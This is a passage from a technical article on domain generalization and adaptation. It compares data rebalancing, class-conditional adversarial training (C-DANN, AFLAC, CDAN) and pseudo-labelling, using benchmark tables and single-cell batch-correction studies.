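| 10% | 50 | 5 | 360 |
| 5% | 25 | 10 | 190 |
| 2% | 10 | 25 | 78 |
| 1% | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 250 | 8 |

In the last row, two patients account for half of the total weight, so the model can learn to treat any quirk of their images as a sign of illness or health.

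If a cell is empty, the formula divides by zero. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by assuming that every combination of class and attribute occurs in the data. WISDM violates the assumption, since some of its users never jog. A developer could leave jogging out of the domain loss for those users, or merge several users into one domain so that every cell has some data. However, the discriminator would then no longer penalize differences between users in the same merged domain.

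For cells that are merely small, the developer can cap the weights. In the original example, a cap of 3 raises the effective sample size from 360 to 543 and leaves 0.046 bits of dependence between clinic and diagnosis, less than a tenth of the original amount.

### Weighting, oversampling and undersampling

Instead of weighting the losses, a developer can repeat rare examples (oversampling) or discard common ones (undersampling). Oversampling the 1,000 patients to 450 entries in each of the four cells gives 1,800 entries, but each rare cell still has only 50 distinct patients and the effective sample is still 360. Undersampling keeps 50 patients per cell, or 200 in total. It often does well with large networks, even though it has the smallest effective sample.

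Part of the reason is that networks train on small batches. Under weighting, a random batch of 20 patients contains two rare patients on average, each with a weight of 5, and 12% of batches contain none. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) showed in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that weighting and resampling give the same gradient on average, but that the gradient can vary much more under weighting. If a group has a share *f* of the data and a target share *a*, its contribution to the average squared gradient is proportional to *a*²/*f* under weighting and to *a* under resampling. For the rare patients, these values are 2.5 and 0.5.

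In one example from An and colleagues, a model with a single parameter can settle at either of two points, and the better one depends on a group that makes up 10% of the data but should make up 60%. At a learning rate of 0.5, the average squared distance from the better point grows by 30% per step under weighting and shrinks by 45% under resampling. A lower learning rate would prevent this instability, but in a second example weighting favours the worse point even at a low rate.

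Large networks can also memorize the few rare examples. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks on CelebA and on a set of online comments labelled toxic or not. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and spurious attribute. When they balanced the classes by oversampling or weighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed over long training runs until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the networks overfitted the rarest group. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. They balanced only the classes, and balancing every cell would repeat the rarest images even more often.

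Undersampling avoids repeating examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), a large network trained on an undersampled CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a smaller network trained with weighted examples. Increasing network size raised the worst-group error with weighting but lowered it with undersampling.

But undersampling by class can shrink a group that is already small. When LaBonte and colleagues cut the number of landbirds in Waterbirds to match the waterbirds, they also discarded most of the few landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. Undersampling by cell doesn't have this problem. As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues also proposed discarding some of the common examples and oversampling the rare ones to balance. For the clinics, keeping 150 patients in each common cell would mean repeating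 each rare patient three times instead of nine, with an effective sample of 300.

### When balancing is not enough

Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing works if the class causes the useful features, the link between class and attribute is purely spurious, and the useful features can be separated from the attribute. They tested such a case with handwritten digits that had a strip of red or blue noise at the top. In training, the strip's colour was strongly linked to the class. On test images without that link, balancing raised accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0% and worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. A classifier could no longer recover the colour from the features, even though training included no invariance penalty.

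Two changes to the digits made balancing fail. When a second attribute that had not been balanced was also linked to the class, accuracy was only 64.7%. Similarly, balancing by clinic would leave a shortcut if both clinics used a portable scanner for their sickest patients. When the colour depended on the digit as well as the attribute, worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

If the input causes the class, balancing can also make useful features depend on the domain. In the earlier example of clinics with different diagnostic habits, half of the patients at each clinic have a shadow, but clinic A diagnoses 65% of its patients as ill and clinic B diagnoses 35%. Weighting the patients so that 50% at each clinic are diagnosed as ill changes the share with a shadow to 42% at clinic A and 58% at clinic B. Marginal invariance was the correct requirement for the original data, but on the balanced data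 it would penalize features that encode the shadow.

Schrouff and colleagues found signs of this conflict with product reviews, where the text determines whether readers find a review helpful. With the same marginal penalty, models trained on balanced data were less accurate than those trained on the original data. When the input determines the label in this way, developers should therefore use the penalty without balancing.

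### Balancing compared with invariance penalties

The benchmarks described earlier seldom isolated the dependence between domain and class. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) isolated it for text from two sources. In training, the positive class made up about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other. The test data reversed these proportions but kept the overall shares of classes and sources the same. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, where each group is a combination of source and class.

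| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Hospital mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| DANN | 85 | 36 | 52 | 57 |
| MMD | 85 | 38 | 51 | 58 |
| Oversampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Undersampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

DANN had little effect, while balancing raised the average by 7 or 8 points. Undersampling did as well as oversampling, even though it keeps only about 40% of the data at these proportions. These results agree with *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which found that simple balancing matched more complex methods. But Tan and colleagues did not combine DANN with balancing, so we can't tell from their results whether an adversary helps further once the dependence is gone.

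Makar and colleagues did test a combination. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays after selecting the data so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had it. Some networks had the weights above on the class loss and no invariance penalty. Others had an MMD penalty on differences between the sexes, with the weights on both the class loss and the penalty or on neither. They also proved, for a simple linear model, that an unweighted penalty excludes the best predictor if it is strict enough. On test data in which sex and pneumonia were unrelated, the AUCs were:

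| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.62 |
| Weighted class loss, no penalty | 0.69 |
| Unweighted class loss and penalty | 0.70 |
| Weighted class loss and penalty | 0.75 |

The combination performed best, but the figure for standard training may be unreliable. Standard training scored only 0.71 on test data with the same correlation between domain and class as the training data, where using domain as a shortcut should help. Training with a weighted class loss scored 0.86 on the same data.

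### The Müller and Berens benchmark

The most direct test of adversarial training with and without balancing comes from Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They used three image datasets, each with a two-valued confounder that plays the role of the domain:

- In Morpho-MNIST, the class is whether a digit is low or high, and the confounder is thin or thick writing.
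- In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the class is whether there is fluid around the lungs, and the confounder is the patient's sex.
- In a set of retinal scans, the class is whether there are drusen (deposits under the retina), and the confounder is an artificial filter that imitates noise from the scanner.

The training images were selected so that each class and each value of the confounder made up about half of the data, but class and confounder matched in 95% of the images, such as low digits in thin writing. The mutual information between class and confounder is therefore about 0.71 bits, more than in the two-clinic example. One test set had no link between them, and another reversed the link, so that 95% of its images had combinations rare in training.

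Rebalancing meant oversampling the rare combinations. The adversarial method was DANN. The other three methods split the features into two parts, one for predicting the class and one for predicting the confounder, and penalize a measure of dependence between them:

- Distance correlation looks at pairs of images and measures whether pairs that are far apart in one part of the features also tend to be far apart in the other.
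- Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains an extra network to distinguish real combinations of the two parts from shuffled ones, which gives a lower bound on their mutual information.
- MMD compares the distribution of one part with the distribution of the other.

The table gives AUC in percent for predicting the class, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Digits, no link | Digits, reversed | X-rays, no link | X-rays, reversed | Retina, no link | Retina, reversed |
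|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95 | 88 | 79 | 46 | 92 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 97 | 88 | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 97 | 96 | 83 | 64 | 97 | 93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 97 | 96 | 85 | 72 | 97 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 96 | 92 | 79 | 49 | 95 | 88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 98 | 88 | 85 | 99 | 98 |
| MINE | 96 | 98 | 88 | 85 | 97 | 97 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 96 | 97 | 86 | 84 | 98 | 97 |
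| MMD | 96 | 91 | 74 | 49 | 94 | 82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 | 97 | 82 | 77 | 97 | 93 |

On the datasets' original test images, the scores were 96 to 99 for digits and 98 or 99 for retinal scans. The X-ray scores were the same as without a link.

Distance correlation with rebalancing had the best or joint best score in every column. Its advantage over rebalancing alone was at most 1 point on digits and X-rays, but 8 points on retinal scans with the link reversed, where the scores for rebalancing alone had a standard deviation of 9 points. MINE without rebalancing did almost as well but took 52 minutes to converge on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

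Splitting the features does not by itself avoid the conflict between invariance and accuracy. If one part determines the class and the other determines the confounder, the mutual information between the two parts is at least I(d;y), which is 0.71 bits here. Rebalancing lowers that minimum to zero, which may be why it improved distance correlation so much on the X-rays. That explanation doesn't account for why MINE did well without rebalancing.

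After training with MMD and rebalancing, a simple classifier could identify the writing style from the digit features 98% of the time. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem is that the MMD penalty does not measure dependence between the two parts of the features. If the two parts were identical, their distributions would match and the penalty would be about zero, even though each part could be predicted perfectly from the other.

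For adversarial training, the table gives the AUC on the reversed test sets, with its standard deviation over the five runs, followed by the accuracy of the same kind of classifier at identifying the confounder from the features used to predict the class. Both are in percent. The classifier was tested on images without a link, where guessing gives 50%.

| Training | Digits | X-rays | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
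| Adversarial | 96 ± 1; 59 | 64 ± 4; 69 | 93 ± 5; 76 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 96 ± 1; 55 | 72 ± 9; 61 | 92 ± 4; 65 |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0; 84 | 84 ± 5; 67 | 90 ± 9; 80 |

Adversarial training alone beat standard training on all three datasets, despite the strong dependence. Full invariance on the training data would have limited training accuracy to 55%, so the networks must have been far from invariant. Adding rebalancing left less information about the confounder in every case, but it clearly raised the AUC only on the X-rays. Even there, the combination scored 12 points below rebalancing alone, so the dependence was not the only problem with adversarial training. Unstable training or overfitting to repeated images might explain the remaining gap, but the experiment did not test either.

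Müller and Berens also varied the share of training images that matched the link from 70% to 98%, always testing on the reversed link. On digits, no method did much better than standard training when the share was 85% or lower. At 98%, rebalancing, MINE, and distance correlation with rebalancing gained about 25 to 30 points. On retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%.

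On X-rays, adversarial training deteriorated once the proportion of matching images passed 90%, but with rebalancing it remained stable up to 98%. The theory predicts this difference if the dependence between domain and class causes the failure. On retinal scans, however, adversarial training fell behind the best methods at 98% both with and without rebalancing. At 98%, the effective sample size after rebalancing is only 8% of the actual size, so the rebalanced version may have fallen behind because it had too few distinct rare images, rather than because of the dependence.

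## Making the invariance conditional on the class

Rebalancing removes the dependence between domain and class from the training data. A developer can instead leave the data unchanged and change what the discriminator compares. If it compares ill patients only with other ill patients, the encoder is no longer penalized for representing illness just because most ill patients come from clinic A. The goal becomes class-conditional invariance, and the penalty applies only to I(h;d|y), the domain information that an encoder can remove without losing the class. Three algorithms are designed to achieve this invariance when every training example has a true class label.

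### A discriminator for each class

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, give each class its own discriminator. One training step works like this:

1. The encoder computes the features h for a batch of examples, and the class predictor gives the class loss L_y.
2. Each example's features go to the discriminator for its true class, which predicts the domain.
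3. The domain loss is an average within each combination of domain and class, summed over the combinations:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\sum_{y}\sum_{d}\frac{1}{N_{dy}}\sum_{i \in (d,y)} \ln q_y(d|h_i),$$

where N_dy is the number of examples with domain d and class y, and q_y is the discriminator for class y.

4. The discriminators adjust to lower L_con, while the encoder and class predictor adjust to lower L_y − γL_con. A gradient reversal layer supplies the minus sign, as in DANN.

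The averaging in step 3 gives clinic B's 10 ill patients the same total weight as clinic A's 90. If the features record only the diagnosis, the discriminator for ill patients can't exceed 50% accuracy, so the encoder can't lower its loss by removing information about the diagnosis.

A single discriminator can do the same job if it receives the class as an extra input. Without the averaging, its lowest possible loss is

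$$H(d|h,y) = H(d|y) - I(h;d|y).$$

The table of counts fixes H(d|y), so the encoder in effect minimizes H(y|h) + γI(h;d|y). In the clinic example, features that record only the diagnosis give a loss of 0 at every γ, which is the minimum. The fully invariant features from the earlier example give a loss of 0.8 + 0.27γ. They now also incur a domain penalty because, among ill patients, their ambiguous code occurs only at clinic A.

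Discriminators for rare classes train on few examples and may overfit them. Li and colleagues therefore add another discriminator, trained on all classes, with the examples weighted so that every class counts equally within each domain. For the clinics, the weights are 0.56 and 5, as in the previous section. Later benchmarks call the combined method C-DANN. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, it needs two more classifiers than there are classes, or nine for PACS.

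Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four target domains. The digits were rotated by four angles, with 80 to 160 training images per combination of digit and angle.

| Training | Rotated digits | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| One ordinary discriminator | 87.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| One discriminator per class | 86.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
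| One weighted discriminator | 88.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| Per-class and weighted together | 88.2 | 69.6 | 68.9 |

The full method beat an ordinary discriminator by 0.9 to 1.4 points. On the digits, where each class had little data, the per-class discriminators alone did worse than an ordinary one, which is consistent with the worry about overfitting. On PACS, they did best without the weighted discriminator. But Li and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty for these figures, and in DomainBed, two years later, C-DANN scored slightly below DANN on PACS.

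The ordinary discriminator also beat standard training on every target in all three datasets, so in these tests marginal invariance caused no apparent harm that conditioning would need to fix.

Class-conditional invariance alone does not make a model right for a new domain. Li and colleagues note that the joint distribution of features and classes stays the same across domains only if the class proportions do too, and *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) states the same condition. Li and colleagues balance the classes in training, so their guarantee covers a target domain with balanced classes. They argue that other proportions in the target matter little if the features leave almost no doubt about the class.

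### A discriminator over domain-class pairs

Cicek and Soatto (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Regularized Conditional Alignment*, use one discriminator that predicts the domain and the class together. With two clinics and two diagnoses it has four outputs. Cicek and Soatto designed the method for a target domain without labels, where predicted classes stand in for true ones, but they also analysed it with true labels. In that case a training step has two parts:

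1. The discriminator learns the true pair by lowering −ln q(d,y|h). For an ill patient from clinic A, the right answer is "A, ill".
2. The encoder lowers −ln q(d′,y|h), where d′ is the other domain. For the same patient, it tries to produce the answer "B, ill".

The class predictor trains on its own loss as usual. Because the encoder's goal changes the clinic and keeps the diagnosis, the encoder can't succeed by making ill patients look healthy. With an ideal discriminator, its average loss splits into

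$$H(y|h) + \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(d'|h,y)\right].$$

The first term is lowest when the features determine the class. The second is lowest when the features carry no information about the domain within each class, since any variation in p(d|h,y) around its class average raises it. Both terms can be minimized at once, whatever the class proportions. Cicek and Soatto likewise prove that the best solution aligns each class across the domains while keeping the classes apart.

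The loss is hard to interpret when the proportions are unequal. For the clinics, its minimum is 3.0 bits, because a discriminator that receives only "ill" gives "B, ill" a probability of 10%. With more than two domains, the developer must also choose which other domain the encoder should imitate.

### AFLAC

Akuzawa and colleagues keep DANN's ordinary discriminator, which sees only the features, and change what the encoder tries to make it output. Their method is called AFLAC, for adversarial feature learning with accuracy constraint. It alternates between two updates after one calculation from the table of counts:

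1. Compute p(d|y), the share of each class's training examples that comes from each domain.
2. Update the discriminator to lower −ln q(d|h), exactly as in DANN.
3. Update the encoder and class predictor to lower

$$L_y + \gamma \sum_d p(d|y)\ln\frac{p(d|y)}{q(d|h)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target p(d|y) and the discriminator's output. The target depends only on the diagnosis. For the clinics, it is (0.9, 0.1) for every ill patient, including those from clinic B, and (0.1, 0.9) for every healthy one.

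AFLAC's penalty is 0.531 bits if the discriminator outputs (0.5, 0.5) for an ill patient, which DANN would count as success. Features that also reveal the scanner are penalized too. If they let the discriminator give the right clinic a probability of 99%, the penalty is 0.21 bits for an ill patient from clinic A and 5.5 bits for one from clinic B, or 0.74 bits on average. Features that record only the diagnosis have no penalty and no class loss, so they are optimal at any γ, whereas DANN begins to blur the diagnosis at a weight of 1.18.

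AFLAC's target amounts to class-conditional invariance whenever the features determine the class. In that case, knowing h includes knowing y, so p(d|h) = p(d|h,y). With an ideal discriminator, the penalty is zero if and only if p(d|h) = p(d|y) for every example. Putting the two together gives

$$p(d|h,y) = p(d|y),$$

which means that the features carry no information about the domain within any class. The argument also runs in reverse, so class-conditionally invariant features that determine the class always meet the target.

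Class-conditional invariance and AFLAC's goal differ if the features leave doubt about the class. For example, the shadow appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at both clinics, so features that record only the shadow are exactly class-conditionally invariant, and a discriminator that also receives the diagnosis would produce no penalty. But 74% of the patients with a shadow come from clinic A, while AFLAC's target is 90% for ill patients and 10% for healthy ones, so AFLAC's penalty is 0.358 bits.

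Adding a weak trace of the scanner that indicates the right clinic 70% of the time to these features reduces the penalty slightly, to 0.354 bits, and also helps to predict the diagnosis. AFLAC would therefore leave the trace in place however large γ was, whereas training against a discriminator that is given the class would remove it at a high enough weight. Giving the discriminator the class is therefore safer for data with ambiguous images or noisy diagnoses.

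### How AFLAC performed

Akuzawa and colleagues ran their experiments in 2019, with networks that are small by current standards. The main test used the rotated digits mentioned earlier, a dataset called Biased and Rotated MNIST. Each of the digits 5 to 9 has 100 images at each of six angles. The number of images of each digit from 0 to 4 varies:

| Version | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | I(d;y) in bits, 0° as target |
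|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 25 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 0.073 |

They also used PACS, WISDM with 16 users as the target domain, and IEMOCAP with ten speakers and four emotions. They compared AFLAC with standard training, DANN and their own version of Li and colleagues' method. The ablation in the table replaces AFLAC's target distribution, p(d|y), with p(d). Its goal is marginal invariance, as in DANN, but its encoder is trained in the same way as AFLAC's, so comparing it with AFLAC isolates the effect of conditioning on the class. The table shows average accuracies on the target domains, in percent.

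| Dataset | Standard | DANN | Per-class discriminators | Ablation | AFLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, version 1 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Digits, version 2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| Digits, version 3 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| PACS | 67.4 | 67.2 | not tested | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| WISDM | 84.0 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| IEMOCAP | 62.4 | 60.3 | not tested | 63.3 | 64.0 |

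AFLAC had the highest average on every dataset, tied with the per-class discriminators on WISDM. But its lead over standard training was only about two points on the digits, 1.6 on IEMOCAP, 0.6 on PACS, and 0.4 on WISDM. The WISDM difference is no larger than the standard errors. DANN also beat standard training on all three versions of the digits, where Akuzawa and colleagues had deliberately made domain and class dependent.

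The ablation shows that much of AFLAC's lead over DANN does not come from conditioning on the class. In version 2 of the digits, replacing DANN's objective with a divergence from p(d) gained 1.3 points, and changing the target to p(d|y) gained only 0.5 more. On IEMOCAP, the same two changes gained 3.0 and 0.7 points. Matching a fixed distribution may be more stable than trying to make a discriminator fail.

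On the digits, the gain from conditioning rose with the dependence between domain and class, as the theory predicts. It was 0.5 points in version 2, 0.9 in version 1 and 1.3 in version 3. With the unrotated digits as the target, Akuzawa and colleagues also compared the two groups of digits by F-measure, which combines the share of a digit's images that the model identifies with the share of its predictions of that digit that are correct. In version 3, AFLAC beat the ablation by 3.5 points on the digits 0 to 4, whose image counts varied across domains, and was 0.1 points worse on the others. In version 1, the gains were 3.2 and 1.6 points respectively. In version 2, where the dependence was weakest, the digits with constant counts gained slightly more.

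The results on PACS are less consistent. AFLAC beat standard training by 1.3 points on photos and 2.3 on art paintings, but lost by 1.3 on sketches. The two tied on cartoons, where the dependence among the sources is strongest.

The most striking result is for one male speaker in IEMOCAP. Standard training recognized his emotions with 76.6% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for DANN, 64.7% for the ablation and 74.3% for AFLAC. A poorly chosen invariance weight is at least as plausible a cause of DANN's low accuracy as erased class information, given that validation picked far too large a weight in one of these tests. The dependence among the source speakers was only 0.045 bits in this speaker's test. In the session with the strongest dependence, 0.120 bits, DANN matched standard training on one speaker and trailed it by 1.1 points on the other.

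This one speaker also determines the averages. Averaged over the other nine speakers, DANN scores 61.7% and standard training 60.9%, while the ablation scores 63.2% and AFLAC 62.9%. The IEMOCAP results therefore give little support to the claim that conditioning on the class helps.

AFLAC's tolerance of large weights is better supported. The gap between AFLAC and its ablation widened at weights of 10 and 100. In one of the tests where full invariance did better, that advantage depended on a weight of 1, and its accuracy dropped quickly at 10 and 0.01. A developer without target data can't count on finding such a narrow optimum.

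### Small cells, wrong labels and missing combinations

All three algorithms depend on the table of counts, and they fail in different ways when some counts are small. With 100 patients per clinic, the discriminator for ill patients has only 10 examples from clinic B. It can memorize them, and the encoder then learns to hide the quirks of those 10 images. A single discriminator that receives the class can apply what it learns about scanners from one diagnosis to the others. AFLAC's discriminator pools all the patients, and the method needs only the proportions p(d|y), but these are also uncertain when a class has few patients. If a dataset contains 20 patients with a disease and 90% of them come from one clinic, the standard error of that share is about 7 percentage points.

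Wrong labels bring back some of the pressure to erase the class. Suppose a random 5% of the diagnosis labels at each clinic are wrong, and the features record only the true diagnosis. Of the patients labelled ill, 99% are really ill at clinic A but only 68% at clinic B, where healthy patients are so common that the few mislabelled ones make up a large share of those labelled ill. A discriminator given the label can therefore still use the true diagnosis to guess the clinic. The features carry 0.115 bits about the clinic beyond what the label reveals, about a fifth of the 0.531 bits that DANN would penalize.

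In their work on images sent over a wireless link, Li and colleagues prove a general limit for data in which both domains have the same class proportions. If a share δ of the labels is wrong and there are K classes, the quantity that the discriminators measure differs from I(h;d|y) by at most

$$-\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) + \delta\log_2(K-1).$$

For two classes and 5% wrong labels, this bound is 0.29 bits, which is too loose to be reassuring when the domains differ by less than that.

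Conditioning on the class can't help with a class that occurs in only one domain. If every ill patient comes from clinic A, the discriminator for ill patients always predicts "A", its loss is zero, and the encoder gets no signal from it. In the version with domain-class pairs, the encoder is trained to make the discriminator predict "B, ill" for these patients. No training example has that label, so the discriminator learns to give it a probability near zero, and the encoder's loss grows without limit. A developer would have to leave such classes out of this loss.

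If every ill patient comes from clinic A, AFLAC's target for ill patients becomes (1, 0), and features that identify clinic A's scanner match it perfectly. If every healthy patient also comes from clinic B, the confounding is complete, and an encoder that captures only the scanner gets a perfect score on the whole objective.

### Cell types and laboratory batches

Single-cell biology provides some of the most direct evidence that aligning domains can merge classes. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Differences in laboratory, protocol and species affect the measurements, so biologists try to remove these batch effects before pooling datasets. The batch is the domain and the cell type is the class, although many methods do not use cell types during training. Samples often contain very different mixes of cell types. If a method removes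 too much of the variation between batches, distinct cell types merge, which biologists call over-correction.

Hrovatin, Moinfar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects*, combined 263,140 pancreas cells from mice with 192,203 from humans. They added an adversary to a standard model. As they raised its weight, acinar cells, which make digestive enzymes, increasingly mixed with immune cells, and at the highest weight insulin-producing beta cells mixed with them too. GLUE, an established adversarial method, also mixed unrelated cell types, both in the same data and in two other pairs of datasets, from the retina and fat tissue. The model without an adversary separated these types easily.

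Hrovatin and colleagues attribute the mixing to unequal proportions of cell types, as the theory does. GLUE is designed to prevent this by giving less weight to cells from unbalanced populations, which it identifies in a preliminary round of alignment. That was not enough here, perhaps because the preliminary groups were wrong. Hrovatin and colleagues' alternative translates each cell into the other system and compares it only with its own translation. It mixed fewer cell types than GLUE.

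Common measures of success can hide over-correction. Andreatta, Hérault and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised integration of single-cell transcriptomics data*, simulated three batches, one with two cell types in equal parts and two with one type each. A popular score called iLISI estimates how many batches are represented among each cell's neighbours. It was about 1.75 when the data had no batch effects and about 2.75 when the differences between cell types had also been erased, so a developer who maximized it would choose the data without those differences. Andreatta and colleagues propose computing iLISI within each cell type, which gave the two cases similar scores.

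Non-adversarial methods can over-correct too. *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation* compares methods on a single kind of immune cell, some of them experimentally altered, using an over-correction score on which 0 means little risk. The adversarial method from *scDREAMER for atlas-level integration of single-cell datasets* scored above 0.35, as did Seurat and Harmony, which have no discriminator. The paper's own method, scCobra, scored 0.038. Scanorama scored 0, but only because it barely aligned the batches. *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses* (Antonsson and Melsted, 2025) tested eight widely used methods and found that seven introduced detectable artifacts.

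Cell-type labels help most when cell types are unbalanced, as expected from the theory. Andreatta and colleagues' own method, STACAS, aligns batches using pairs of apparently equivalent cells, and it can discard pairs whose labels differ. On a pancreas dataset with balanced cell types, the labels brought no advantage. When they made the same dataset increasingly unbalanced, the three methods that use labels rose in the rankings, while the method that was best on balanced data dropped sharply. In the main benchmark, a fifth of the labels these methods received were shuffled and another 15% were missing.

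A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, objects that such comparisons arguably favour methods that use cell-type labels, since the benchmarks also use cell types for scoring. Corrupting the training labels reduces that advantage but does not remove it.

*LeCellModel* (Karin, Bakulin and Yosef, 2026) also describes a discriminator that receives the class. Its gene-expression model has an adversary that predicts the batch, and in an optional version this adversary also receives 32 learned numbers that represent the cell type. Karin et al. recommend this version when reliable cell-type labels are available, but all of their reported results use the ordinary adversary.

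Marginal invariance can help preserve classes at moderate strength, although it can erase them at higher strength. When Karin and colleagues removed the ordinary adversary, the score for preserving cell types fell from 0.73 to 0.69 on lung data, from 0.85 to 0.73 on heart data and from 0.81 to 0.66 on pancreas data. This is probably because strong batch effects split one cell type into several clusters, so some alignment makes the types easier to recognize. Each figure without the adversary comes from a single run, but the drops on the heart and pancreas data are far larger than the variation between runs of the full model.

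Conditioning on cell type protects only the types that someone has labelled. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* describes a search for rare premalignant cells that closely resembled their normal counterparts. Batch correction merged them into the normal clusters. If such cells carried the label of their normal type and were more common in some batches than others, training with a class-conditional adversary would also push the model to remove the features that distinguish them. The clinics have the same problem if "ill" covers both mild and severe cases and clinic A treats most of the severe ones.

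Sometimes a better choice of domain avoids the conflict. The adversarial model in *Liam tackles complex multimodal single-cell data integration challenges* can treat either each sample or each replicate as a batch, where replicates are repeated measurements under the same condition. As the adversary's weight increased from 1 to 1,000, the differences between experimental conditions gradually disappeared with samples as batches but remained across a wide range of weights with replicates as batches, because replicates of one condition should differ mainly for technical reasons.

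## Repairs when the target domain has no labels

Rebalancing and class-conditional training need a class label for every example. In domain adaptation, clinic A supplies images and diagnoses but clinic B supplies only images. As before, 90% of clinic A's patients are ill and 10% of clinic B's, but the developer doesn't know the figure for clinic B. To work without clinic B's diagnoses, the developer can use the model's own predictions as labels, estimate how many of the clinic's patients are ill, or loosen the requirement on the features.

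### Giving the discriminator the predicted class

CDAN, the conditional variant of DANN in the benchmark tests above, multiplies every feature by every predicted class probability and passes the products to the discriminator (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017, *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*). Suppose an image has the features (2, 5) and the class predictor gives illness a probability of 90%. The discriminator then receives (1.8, 4.5) as the "ill" copy of the features and (0.2, 0.5) as the "healthy" copy. When predictions are confident, one copy is close to zero, so a single discriminator can compare patients predicted ill with each other. Appending the probabilities to the features instead worked less well. If there are more than 4,096 products, CDAN uses a smaller number of random combinations.

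On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, average target accuracy was 46.1% without adaptation, 57.6% with DANN and 63.8% with CDAN. On ImageCLEF-DA, which has 12 balanced classes, the figures were 80.7%, 85.0% and 87.1%. Researchers still use the method. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applied it to sound recordings from different devices, and Ito, Tanji and colleagues (2026) applied it to measurements of quantum states in *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows*.

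CDAN does not remove the conflict between alignment and unequal class proportions. Adding the two copies gives back the original features (1.8 + 0.2 = 2), so the products give an ideal discriminator no more information than the features alone. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use this equivalence in their theory and prove that Zhao and colleagues' lower bound on the joint error also applies to CDAN. For the clinics, a perfect score still requires the encoder to give the "ill" code to 90% of clinic B's patients. CDAN's better results must come from what is easy for real discriminators to learn, and those results were on datasets with fairly balanced classes.

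### Mistakes that confirm themselves

A developer could instead use the class-conditional methods from the previous section, with predicted classes, called pseudo-labels, in place of clinic B's diagnoses. If each clinic has equal weight within each class, the methods no longer penalize features that record only the diagnosis. The result depends on how good the pseudo-labels are.

Suppose a classifier trained at clinic A correctly labels 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy patients at both clinics. Among 100 patients at clinic B, it labels 9 of the 10 ill patients and 9 of the 90 healthy ones as ill, so half of its "ill" pseudo-labels are wrong. Among 100 patients in clinic A's proportions, 90 ill and 10 healthy, it would label 82 as ill and be right about 81 of them. A change in class proportions can therefore make many of the pseudo-labels for one class wrong, even if the classifier's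 accuracy within each class stays the same.

The discriminator for "ill" now compares clinic A's ill patients with these 18 patients from clinic B. To fool it, the encoder learns to give all 18, including the 9 who are healthy, features similar to those of clinic A's ill patients. The class predictor then labels those 9 as ill with more confidence, and they keep the same pseudo-label in the next round. The class loss cannot correct the mistake because it covers only clinic A. The discriminator's failure to tell the clinics apart doesn't reveal the mistake either, because that failure is the goal of training.

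Long and colleagues recognized the danger of conditioning on uncertain predictions. A variant of CDAN gives each example the weight

$$1 + e^{-H(\hat y)}$$

in the domain loss, where H(ŷ) is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities in nats. They found that the exponential term was close to 1 for correct predictions and much smaller for incorrect ones. The variant raised accuracy on Office-Home from 63.8% to 65.8%. With two classes, though, the weight is 2 for a certain prediction and 1.5 for a completely undecided one, so the filter is weak for a yes-or-no diagnosis. With 65 classes, an undecided prediction has a weight of only 1.02. In neither case does the filter help with confident mistakes, which are the mistakes that self-confirmation produces.

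### Estimating the target's class proportions

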